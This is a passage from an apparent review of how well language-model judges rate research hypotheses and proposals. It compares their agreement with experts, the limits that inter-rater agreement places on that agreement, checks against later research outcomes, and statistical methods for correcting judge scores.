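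The correlations probably understate what the judges can do. One author may give a typical hypothesis a 3 and another a 7, and a judge cannot adjust its scores to match each author's scale. These differences lower the correlation even if the judge ranks each author's five hypotheses in the same order as the author does.

Comparing pairs of hypotheses rated by the same author avoids this problem. Bao and colleagues used 5,000 such pairs in which the author had rated one hypothesis higher. They first inferred each judge's preference from the scores it gave the two hypotheses separately, then asked the judge directly which was better.

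| Judge | Novelty: from scores, direct choice | Feasibility: from scores, direct choice | Probability: from scores, direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43%, 61% | 41%, 59% | 55%, 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41%, 55% | 40%, 56% | 48%, 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30%, 53% | 36%, 58% | 43%, 60% |

Bao and colleagues count it as an error when a judge gives both hypotheses the same score. Gemini's accuracy of 30% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, but because of this rule it doesn't mean that Gemini gave higher scores to the hypotheses authors disliked. A judge that tied 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also be right 30% of the time. Asking for a direct choice removes the ties, which probably explains most of the improvement.

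Even when the judges chose directly between two hypotheses, they did only slightly better than guessing. Their answers also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two hypotheses or reworded the question, for example from "Is A better than B?" to "Is B worse than A?"

The judges also scored the authors' own hypotheses, and rated the machine-written ones as more novel, on average 7.30 against 6.20 with DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 against 4.36 with Gemini. The authors rated only the machine-written hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the judges were wrong. The experts in RQ-Bench compared human and machine-written questions and tended to prefer the human ones.

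Authors know their own puzzles better than almost anyone, but they aren't neutral raters. They knew an AI had written the hypotheses, and when a hypothesis resembled their own, they rated it more probable and feasible but less novel. Since nobody else rated the same hypotheses, the study can't show whether a disagreement between a judge and an author came from the judge's mistake or the author's personal taste.

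### Researchers comparing full proposals

*Ideation Arena* used full research proposals and a broader group of raters. The proposals came from 14 language models and from five research agents, each built on two models. Every system worked from the same titles and abstracts of earlier papers. The raters were 105 active computer-science researchers, from PhD students to faculty and industry researchers, who judged proposals in the fields they listed as their own.

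The researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons without knowing which systems had written the proposals. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. They also compared the proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity.

Fourteen models then judged the same pairs. On overall quality, counting an expert's tie as half a match, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the experts most often, at 72.6%, and GPT-4o least often, at 59.5%. Most judges scored in the low to middle 60s, while guessing would score 50.6%. Feasibility was the hardest criterion, with scores between 54.9% and 64.6%. Judges had to decide whether an experiment was realistic with available hardware and data, and an unrealistic plan can still sound convincing.

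The ranking of the judges is less certain than these percentages suggest. When the researchers repeated the test on 500 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders, Kimi K2 rose from 65.1% to 70.3% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 68.8% to 65.3%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was no longer available for this check, so its lead remains unconfirmed.

The proposals also varied greatly in quality, which makes many of the pairs easy to judge. The published ratings imply that the top system would beat the bottom one in about 97% of comparisons, and the weakest systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a proposal. The ratings also imply that always picking the proposal from the higher-rated system, without reading either one, would match the experts about 73% of the time if every pairing of systems were equally common. That is as good as the best judge, though the estimate is slightly generous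 because the ratings come from the same expert votes.

A judge could therefore reach 72.6% by separating strong systems from weak ones, even if it couldn't pick the better of two proposals from similar systems. Lit2Test's comparison with student raters has the same weakness. *Ideation Arena* could measure how well judges separate similar systems by reporting their accuracy separately for pairs of systems with similar ratings.

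### A judge that matches the experts

*InsightPro*, which had current models score research ideas on a range of criteria, reports the best result for a judge. GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas, working within six different systems that each produced one idea in each of 12 areas of AI research. Three experts scored the ideas without knowing which system had produced them.

The experts' scores correlated with each other at an average of 0.57 across six criteria. Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Four other judges had lower correlations with the experts, the lowest being 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Astra matched the agreement between experts on every criterion except soundness, where the experts agreed least with each other.

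With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on a single criterion has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.72. The difference between 0.59 and 0.57 is therefore far too small to show that Astra is a better judge than another expert. The comparison also omits Claude Opus 5.5, the second judge in *InsightPro*'s main results, so it supports only Astra's scores. Astra also wrote the ideas, but if it had overrated them all by the same amount, its correlation with the experts would not have changed.

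Another result from *InsightPro* helps explain the trouble with soundness. The systems first wrote a short description of each idea, then expanded it into a detailed plan without changing the core idea. With the expansion, the multi-agent version's average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while its importance score fell slightly. Some increase in soundness is reasonable, because a fuller explanation can answer doubts about whether the method would work. But when a short proposal and a long one are compared on soundness, the difference in scores partly reflects how much detail each contains.

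### Why agreement between experts is not the limit

*InsightPro* concludes that Astra's agreement with the experts supports using it as a judge. That is reasonable, but another judge might do better. A good judge can agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does, because the second expert has personal tastes too.

To see how much better, suppose that each expert's rating combines an opinion that all the experts share with a personal part, and that the personal parts are unrelated. Let r be the correlation between two experts. A perfect judge, meaning one that reports exactly the shared opinion, would then have these correlations:

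with one expert: √r

with the mean of three experts: √(3r / (1 + 2r))

When r is 0.57, the results are 0.75 and 0.89. The second is higher because averaging cancels some of the experts' personal tastes.

*InsightPro* doesn't specify whether the 0.59 compares Astra with one expert at a time or with the mean of all three, and the interpretation depends on which. Dividing 0.59 by the limit for the comparison used estimates how well Astra tracks the experts' shared opinion.

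| What the 0.59 compares Astra with | A perfect judge's correlation | Astra's estimated correlation with the shared opinion | A single expert's correlation with the shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at a time | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The mean of three experts | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Astra would be about as good as an expert in the first case and clearly worse in the second, even though 0.59 is higher than 0.57. In either case, a better judge would be possible. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by comparing the judge with each expert separately, or by comparing both the judge and a held-out expert with the mean of the other experts, as Mukherjee and colleagues did with everyday questions.

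A judge that is "perfect" in this narrow sense would reproduce any prejudice the experts share, and the calculation counts a lone dissenter's opinion as noise even when that opinion is right.

There is a similar limit for paired comparisons. If two experts vote independently and agree on a share A of the pairs, the highest share of votes that any judge could match is

½ × (1 + √(2A − 1))

In *Ideation Arena*, the expert researchers agreed with one another on overall quality 56.8% of the time. If that figure applied to the whole benchmark, with ties counted as half a match, even a perfect judge could match an expert on at most 68% of pairs. But the best judge reached 72.6%, so the 56.8% and 72.6% figures must come from different pairs or different ways of counting. Perhaps the pairs that several experts rated were harder than the rest, or the two calculations treat ties differently.

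*Ideation Arena* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the same criterion. That indicates much stronger agreement than 56.8% does and would put the limit at about 87%, so it is unclear whether the best judges are close to the limit or far below it.

Disagreement about individual proposals matters less when comparing systems. The researchers recalculated the ranking of systems 200 times, each time with a random half of the raters, and the new rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Many noisy votes can be enough to tell which agent writes better proposals, but an agent deciding whether to pursue one question needs a reliable verdict on that question.

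### Why the results differ

The clearest reason that agreement with experts varies is the strength of the judge. In *InsightPro*, five models scored the same ideas, and agreement with the same experts rose from 0.43 for the weakest model to 0.59 for the strongest. Bao and colleagues tested much older models, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But a model that writes better proposals isn't always a better judge. In *Ideation Arena*, the researchers rated GPT-5.1's proposals highest, but it ranked ninth of the 14 judges at judging overall quality.

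A judge could also agree well with one group of raters and badly with another, and none of the studies compared the same judge with several groups. An author who rates a hypothesis about their own paper has spent months on the problem and already favours one answer. A researcher in *Ideation Arena* knows the field but probably not the exact problem. The final-year students in the Lit2Test study were not domain experts.

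Experts' answers also depend on what they are asked. In Bao and colleagues' survey, highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the machine-written hypotheses, even though they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. *Ideation Arena* measured overall quality by asking which idea a researcher would rather develop, so the answers reflect the researcher's interests and resources as well as the idea's merit. A language-model judge has no career or laboratory, so it might agree with experts about an idea's merit but not about whether they would pursue it.

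Criteria with the same name can also differ. Bao and colleagues considered a hypothesis feasible if someone could design a concrete experiment for it. *Ideation Arena* also required the experiment to be realistic with existing data and hardware. A judge can assess feasibility mostly from the text under the first definition, but needs practical knowledge under the second. The RQ-Bench experts compared questions only on non-obviousness, so their disagreement with the judges doesn't show how well the judges would have assessed feasibility.

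### Getting the scores right but the order wrong

A judge's apparent agreement with experts can depend on whether a study compares scores or rankings. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared both, using 70 one-page proposals on language processing and machine learning from 35 student teams, who each submitted a first draft and a revision. Human reviewers and several models scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on the same rubric, then ranked the proposals that addressed the same research question.

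Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 gave scores closest to the reviewers', but its rankings still differed substantially from theirs. This can happen when most proposals are of similar quality. If reviewers give four proposals 3, 3, 4 and 4, a judge that gives each one 3.5 is off by only half a point each time, but its scores don't show which proposals are better.

GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to proposals from teams that had worked with AI than to those from all-human teams, while the human reviewers saw essentially no difference. The disagreement was largest for broad applicability, meaning how widely an idea could be used. Both kinds of team addressed the same research question in only one of the 20 cases, so the proposals differed in topic as well as in the use of AI. The difference in topics can't by itself explain why only GPT-4.1 favoured the AI-assisted proposals, because the reviewers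 scored the same proposals. It could have contributed if GPT-4.1 preferred certain topics.

This kind of bias would be easy to miss in a study such as *InsightPro*, where an AI wrote every idea. A judge could rank machine-written ideas much as experts do but still place too many of them above human ideas when the two are mixed.

### Differences in writing

Some of the agreement between judges and experts could reflect a shared preference for longer proposals, though both groups may be right to value detail. In *Ideation Arena*, experts' ratings of overall quality followed their ratings of specificity especially closely. When comparing systems of similar strength, experts picked the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and judges picked it in 51% to 62% of the comparisons in which they chose a winner.

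The hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey were only one to three sentences long, and all five concerned the same puzzle, so a judge had few clues besides the content. This may partly explain the much lower agreement, though the weaker judges and the single rater are equally plausible explanations.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a method for finding unusual combinations of concepts from papers about language models, and compared it with asking Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose combinations. The same model then wrote up every combination with the same prompt, which reduced differences in writing so that evaluators could compare the choice of concepts. The method's ideas matched the strongest rival's in average rating from human experts, and did better in comparisons of originality and coherence.

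Averages like these can show whether experts and judges favour the same method, but two raters can give a method the same average while disagreeing about every idea it produced. A developer who uses a judge to choose individual questions therefore needs to measure agreement question by question.

### Access to earlier research

A judge that can look up earlier papers should be better at recognising repetition. In Bao and colleagues' study, the judge with web search had the highest correlation with the authors. But it was also a different model from the others, so the search may not explain the result. Testing the same model with and without search would show whether search helps.

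In *InsightPro*'s main evaluation, the judges read a fixed selection of related papers when they scored contribution, importance and soundness, while the experts in the agreement study saw only the research area and the idea. Astra still fell short of expert agreement on soundness, so giving a judge related papers isn't enough to reach it. This is consistent with SoundnessBench, where many of the flaws concern whether a plan tests its own claim, which a judge must work out from the plan.

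Giving judges more information than experts also makes disagreement harder to interpret. If a judge finds a 2025 paper that already answered a question, and the experts don't know of it, the judge's low novelty score will count as an error. A fair comparison would give both the same papers, then let the experts revise their ratings after seeing what the judge found.

### Judges trained on expert preferences

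A developer with enough expert ratings can train a judge on them instead of relying on a prompt. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as a *reward model*, which scores text according to people's preferences. They turned each author's ratings into pairs of hypotheses and trained the model to give the preferred one a higher score, with a larger difference when the author's ratings were further apart.

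Five hypotheses form ten pairs, but an author's preferences in some pairs follow from their preferences in others. An author who prefers the first to the second and the second to the third must also prefer the first to the third. When the researchers included such redundant pairs in training, the model got nearly 90% of its training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones. They therefore kept only four pairs for each author.

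The researchers trained separate models for each field and one general model for all four fields. These are the results on pairs that the models had not seen in training:

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained and tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on all fields, range across the four fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
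| o4-mini Deep Research, direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Bao and colleagues report an average improvement of 14 percentage points over the strongest existing judges, but those judges are existing reward models, the best of which averaged 52%. The biology model averaged 66%, only about six points better than o4-mini Deep Research when o4-mini chose directly between hypotheses. On novelty, the general model was only one or two points better. A trained model also scores each hypothesis separately, so swapping their order can't change its answer, an advantage these figures don't reflect.

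Specialised training helped only when there was enough data. In biology, the specialised model was five points better than the general one on feasibility. In chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the papers, it was right on 48% of feasibility pairs, compared with 59% for the general model. Each criterion also needs its own expert ratings, since models trained only on novelty scored between 41% and 49% on feasibility.

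When judging novelty, the trained models may have relied on how closely a hypothesis resembled the author's own, rather than on broader scientific judgment. Their prompts included each author's hypotheses to represent that author's perspective, and authors tended to call a hypothesis less novel when it resembled theirs. A model could therefore do fairly well on novelty by favouring whichever hypothesis was less similar to the author's. Bao and colleagues could test this by comparing the trained models with a simple rule that uses only that similarity. If the rule did nearly as well, the models would be of little use for a question that no author had already tried to answer.

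The researchers also compare these results with agreement between reviewers, which they put at 61%. They calculated how often two sets of reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair, using reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, most of them in computing. Those reviewers were assessing finished papers, while the scientists in the survey were rating short hypotheses about their own puzzles, mostly in biology and medicine.

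The trained models therefore haven't been shown to agree with a scientist better than a colleague would. Testing this would require a second scientist to rate the same hypotheses. Even if the 61% figure did apply, the limit for a perfect judge would be about 73%, so the models could still improve.

A judge trained on expert ratings learns what the experts valued at the time, and Bao and colleagues warn that it will need recalibration as fields change. A prompted judge has the same problem because it learned from older papers and reviews, but developers of a trained judge know which ratings it learned from and can replace them.

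### When judge scores follow experts

The studies support some conditions for relying on a judge more strongly than others. In this table, "tested" means a study varied the condition or compared it directly, and "inferred" means the explanation fits the results but nobody has isolated it.

| Scores follow experts more closely when | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| the judge is a stronger model | Tested | *InsightPro*: correlations from 0.43 to 0.59 on the same 72 ideas, all about AI research |
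| the criterion is overall quality or specificity, not feasibility | Tested | *Ideation Arena*: lower scores on feasibility for all 14 judges |
| the judge chooses between two hypotheses instead of scoring each | Tested, mostly by removing ties | Bao and colleagues: higher accuracy for all three judges, but unstable answers |
| the judge has trained on enough ratings from the same field and for the same criterion | Tested | Bao and colleagues: gains in biology and social science, mixed results with less data |
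| the batch doesn't mix AI-assisted and human work | Partly tested | Chen and colleagues: GPT-4.1 favoured AI-assisted proposals, but the topics also differed |
| the proposals differ widely in quality or detail | Inferred | *Ideation Arena*: knowing only the systems' ratings would match the best judge |
| the judge can consult earlier research | Inferred | Bao and colleagues: the judge with web search did best, but was a different model |
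| the experts share a clear standard | Inferred | *InsightPro*: experts and judges both agreed least on soundness |
| the judge reads a full proposal, not only a question | Inferred | Better results for the proposals in *Ideation Arena* than for the questions in RQ-Bench, with different judges and experts |

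## Whether high-scored questions lead to good research

Experts who rate an untried proposal are forecasting how it will turn out, so a judge that agrees with them as closely as GPT-6 Astra did in *InsightPro* will share many of their wrong forecasts. Expert ratings also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated the same idea differently on different occasions, although the weight they gave each criterion stayed stable. A firmer test is to compare the scores with how the research turned out.

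### The same ideas before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a model put all the ideas into the same style. Experts then reviewed the ideas without knowing their origin. They rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10) and about equal overall (4.85 versus 4.68).

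The same team then tested the ideas in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had generated 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

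| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: before, after | Change | AI ideas: before, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

Between the idea stage and the finished papers, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. Harsher reviewing of finished papers can't easily explain this, because it should have lowered the human ideas' scores too. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every criterion, but with only 43 projects, these final differences weren't statistically significant. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas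 were better.

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw results marked down methods that barely beat simple alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six of the AI ideas when carrying them out. One proposal had called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised, but the researcher used a language-model judge instead. Leaving these six ideas out of the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

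Within each group, ideas that scored higher before the experiments hardly did better afterward, which matters to anyone using scores to choose between individual questions. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. For excitement scores, it was −0.32 and 0.21. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so a modest positive relationship is still possible.

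Noise in the first ratings probably explains part of this. The researchers in the 2024 study split each idea's reviewers into two halves, and the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores that unreliable can't predict much. They also came from experts, so the execution study doesn't directly test a language-model judge.

### Forecasting which method will work

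Models can learn to make some of these forecasts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on several benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. The trained model picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

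The researchers also gave 45 difficult pairs to experts on the relevant topics. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair lead could be partly luck. Still, the experts' result is a reason to be cautious about treating their opinions as the final standard.

Wen and colleagues slightly understate the performance of models without this training when they say it was no better than random guessing. A prediction counted only if it was right with the two methods in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training. Its choices were clearly consistent, but they were only weakly related to which method worked.

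The trained system's results were less convincing on unpublished ideas from the execution study. It correctly predicted whether an idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%). How good that accuracy is also depends on how many of the ideas succeeded. If two-thirds had failed, always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate.

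Training on real results can matter more than general ability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the better method in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training and test methods came from the same years, so the models may have already seen some of the results. They report that the skill carried over to a later set of pairs from other fields.

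*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tested Claude Opus 5 using 2,653 real experiments in training and running AI models. Opus 5 read a description of each proposed change and predicted how much it would improve the result. Across five research settings, its predicted ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the measured ranking. The correlation rose to 0.77 when Opus 5 could also read the results of earlier experiments in the same setting.

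In one of those settings, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving the model the earlier results at low effort raised the correlation to 0.89. A developer who wants a judge to predict the result of a minimal test should therefore probably start by giving it a record of past tests.

All three studies concerned which method or change would get a better number, which is a narrower question than whether something is worth investigating. The two can conflict, because an experiment will teach researchers little if a model can predict its result with near certainty.

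### Checking questions against later papers

*Historical backtesting* evaluates the questions themselves. Investors backtest a trading strategy by applying it to old prices, and Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, does something similar with scientific literature:

1. Choose a past date and collect papers published up to then.
2. Generate questions from those papers alone, and freeze the wording.
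3. Collect papers published after the date, and find the eight that most resemble each question.
4. Have a judge read their abstracts and label the question as answered, partially addressed, posed by other scientists but still open, or not addressed.
5. Have the judge separately label what happened to the question's premise, for example whether later papers supported or refuted it.

Mao's pilot covered the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. It used ten questions and 1,891 later papers. After human review of the labels, two questions counted as answered, seven as partially addressed and one as posed but open.

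One of the answered questions was about the planet HD 209458 b. An influential analysis had found surprisingly little water in its atmosphere, and the question was whether this was real or a product of the method. Three later analyses independently pointed to the method. Mao counts the question as a success because it led to a correction of an accepted result.

However, people who knew the later literature had edited the questions before freezing them. The original version of this one assumed the shortage of water, and the editors made that an open question. Mao published a log of the edits and argues that they didn't give away the answer, but hindsight may still have influenced the edits.

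Ten out of ten questions receiving attention is also less impressive than it sounds. Mao ran larger sets of questions against 5,754 later papers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and no human review:

| Source of the questions | Number | Received any attention | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random papers | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Template applied to highly cited papers | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
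| Open questions stated in review papers | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 asked for valuable questions | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Template applied to pairs of conflicting papers | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| The same conflicts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

In an active field, even a question about a randomly chosen paper usually gets some attention. GPT-4.1's own questions got the most, but later papers answered them about as rarely as the questions about random papers. Only 5% of GPT-4.1's questions named a specific object, such as a planet, which is why many papers touched on them but few settled them. GPT-4.1 did much better when software found two papers that disagreed and it only had to turn the conflict into a question.

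The labels are unreliable, though. When Mao gave the judge papers retrieved for a different question, it reported attention in 20% of cases, compared with 74% for the right papers. Two human annotators agreed with each other barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had only 0.21 with the professional annotators. The percentages therefore depend heavily on who assigns the labels. Comparisons between sources are safer, because the questions GPT-4.1 drew from conflicting papers were answered more often than its own under all three judges that Mao tried.

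Another concern is that GPT-4.1's training data included papers from after 2020. Mao repeated the test with cutoffs from 2010 to 2024, and later papers answered about the same share of GPT-4.1's own questions for cutoffs before its training data ended (15%) as for cutoffs after (16%), so memory doesn't seem to have raised that share much. To rule it out, Mao froze 200 new questions in August 2026 and will check them against papers from 2027 to 2030.

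### Judge scores and later impact

Mao didn't test whether questions with higher judge scores did better. *HindSight* tests this for research ideas. Llama 3.3 wrote 100 ideas with access to papers from before June 2023 and another 100 without them. Software matched each idea to similar papers from the following 30 months. Each idea got the impact score of its most successful match, based 60% on citations and 40% on publication at a leading conference. An idea with no match got zero.

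The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Their average impact scores were 0.297 for the ideas written with access to papers and 0.119 for the others. Within the first group, these were the correlations between the judge's scores and later impact:

| Judge's criterion | Spearman correlation with later impact |
|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 |
| Expected impact | −0.23 |
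| Feasibility | 0.25 |
| Overall | −0.08 (not significant) |

In the second group, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

*HindSight* concludes that judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some of its examples fit this, such as a vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework that scored 8 out of 10 but matched no later paper. But the method would tend to produce a negative correlation even with a perfect judge of novelty, because an idea gets credit only if it closely resembles a paper published soon afterwards, and the most original ideas are the least likely to resemble one. The lack of any relationship with the overall score is more worrying, although Qwen3-32B is a weak judge by current standards.

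Another problem is that Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may include some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. The training data would have to end before the cutoff for this gap to be the safety margin that *HindSight* describes. Because both groups of ideas came from the same model, the overlap casts more doubt on the match rates than on the difference between the groups.

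Language-model judges do better with finished papers. Across 126 papers, Huang and Zhou found that human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with citations, compared with 0.38 for the best method using a language model and 0.24 for simply asking the model for a score. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that several models' scores followed five-year citations about as well as human reviewers' scores, or better.

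*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared models' scores for biotechnology papers with the papers' later citations in patents. Papers with high scores on one of its measures were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen papers to have high impact. Some papers with little impact also got high scores, so the study recommends against using the scores as precise forecasts for individual papers. This is good evidence that judges can help with screening, but a finished paper includes results that a research question doesn't have.

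*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts more strictly by giving models a frozen set of older evidence and no internet access. The models predicted outcomes such as citations, conference awards and benchmark scores. For awards, they placed each new paper in one of four tiers. The best of 11 models was right 33.6% of the time, and five did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

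The benchmark only indirectly measures how well models judge ideas. The models saw authors' names as well as titles and abstracts, so they could use an author's reputation. The citation counts covered less than a year, and the awards were expert opinions. Ye and colleagues call citations and awards imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea.

### What each measure misses

Carrying out an idea gives the most direct evidence of whether it leads to good research, but it takes a lot of time and money. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, and pay for the researchers and reviewers came to roughly $120,000 before computing costs. Only one person carried out each idea, so a poor result could reflect the person instead of the idea. People assigned human ideas also spent longer on them, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for AI ideas. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally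 on code and faithfulness to the original idea, so differences in how the ideas were carried out are a less likely explanation for the gap.

Some measures of success can also undervalue research questions whose answer is no. The execution study's effectiveness score, like the leaderboard comparisons, rewards methods that beat their rivals. But if composing skills never does worse than learning a new one, researchers have learned something useful even though the proposed threshold doesn't exist. Mao's method handles this better because it counts a refuted premise in a question's favour.

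Papers get more citations when their topics are fashionable or their authors are well known, and citations don't measure every kind of importance. Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers in which review scores did not correlate with a measure of how far a paper disrupted its field. A judge could therefore predict citations well and still miss the questions that change a field's direction.

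Judging questions by whether later papers address them penalises good questions that nobody pursued, sometimes for reasons outside scientists' control. One of Mao's ten questions was whether the James Webb Space Telescope had confirmed predictions about detecting carbon dioxide on the TRAPPIST-1 planets. The first relevant paper appeared in 2024, after the telescope had begun work. If the launch had slipped by five years, the same question would have counted as ignored.

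### Whether better certificates lead to better results

No published study appears to have tested whether research questions with better certificates lead to better research. FirstResearch's evaluation went no further than judges' scores, Lit2Test did not include execution, and HARPA's experiments tested only feasibility.

Mao's results are the closest evidence, because the questions that named a specific object and a way to settle the matter were often the ones that later papers answered. But those questions also came from published disagreements, which scientists already had a reason to resolve. Clear wording may also help a judge recognise an answer. Naming an object isn't enough by itself, since the template questions about conflicting papers all named one and later papers answered only 25% of them.

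A direct test would start with certificates that have a wide range of judge scores. The same agent would run every minimal test without seeing the scores. Experts who also hadn't seen the scores would then assess whether the result settled the question and whether it changed what they would study next, so a question could do well even if its hypothesis was wrong.

Such a study would need about 85 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. At 103 hours per question, that would take nearly 8,800 hours of human work. It would take much less human work for questions that an agent can test in a simulation, such as the one about skills in a gridworld.

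## Correcting judge scores with expert ratings

Expert ratings of a small share of the questions can show how far a judge's scores are off, and the developer can then adjust the scores for the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that using both helps because the average from a small set of expert ratings is imprecise and the average from a large set of judge scores is biased.

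### Correcting an approval rate

Suppose a judge approves 80% of an agent's questions. To estimate how many are sound, a developer needs the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of sound questions it approves, and its *specificity*, the share of unsound questions it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

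true rate = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The average judge in SoundnessBench had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 26% under the standard prompt. Such a judge would approve 74% of questions even if none were sound, and 91.8% if all of them were. An approval rate of 80% is about a third of the way between those two figures:

(0.80 + 0.26 − 1) / (0.918 + 0.26 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.178 ≈ 0.34

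About 34% of the questions are therefore sound. This judge's raw approval rate is higher than the true share of sound questions unless that share is at least 90%.

The denominator, *Youden's J*, is the judge's approval rate for sound questions minus its approval rate for unsound ones. Here it is 0.178, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the approval rate by 5.6. If the judge had approved 78% of the questions, the estimated share of sound questions would be 22%, and at 82% it would be 45%. An approval rate below 74% would make the estimate negative.

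The two error rates are also estimates. Suppose the judge approves 800 of 1,000 questions, and the developer measured its error rates on 100 sound and 100 unsound questions. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 70% for the share of sound questions. If experts had instead rated 200 of the 1,000 questions, chosen at random, and found 34% of them sound, the interval would be about 27% to 40%. With a judge this weak, it is better to have the experts rate the new questions directly and not use the judge.

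Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is the better use of expert ratings. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are sound and the judge can score an unlimited number. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

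No judge in SoundnessBench had exactly these average rates. In Ho and colleagues' results for each model, J ranges from −0.02 for Kimi-Linear to 0.39 for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the interval in the example would narrow to about 15% to 53%. Kimi-Linear approved 86.2% of the low-soundness proposals and 84.6% of the high-soundness ones, so its approvals contain almost no information about soundness for a correction to use.

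### Correcting an average score

For scores on a scale, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that doesn't need error rates:

estimate = judge's average over the large pool + average of (expert score − judge score) on the rated sample

For example, a judge scores 2,000 questions and gives them an average of 7.6 out of 10. Experts and the judge both score another 100 questions from the same source, and the experts' scores are 1.7 points lower on average. The corrected average is 7.6 − 1.7 = 5.9. If the 100 questions are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise:

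variance = (variance of expert − judge differences) / n + (variance of judge scores) / N

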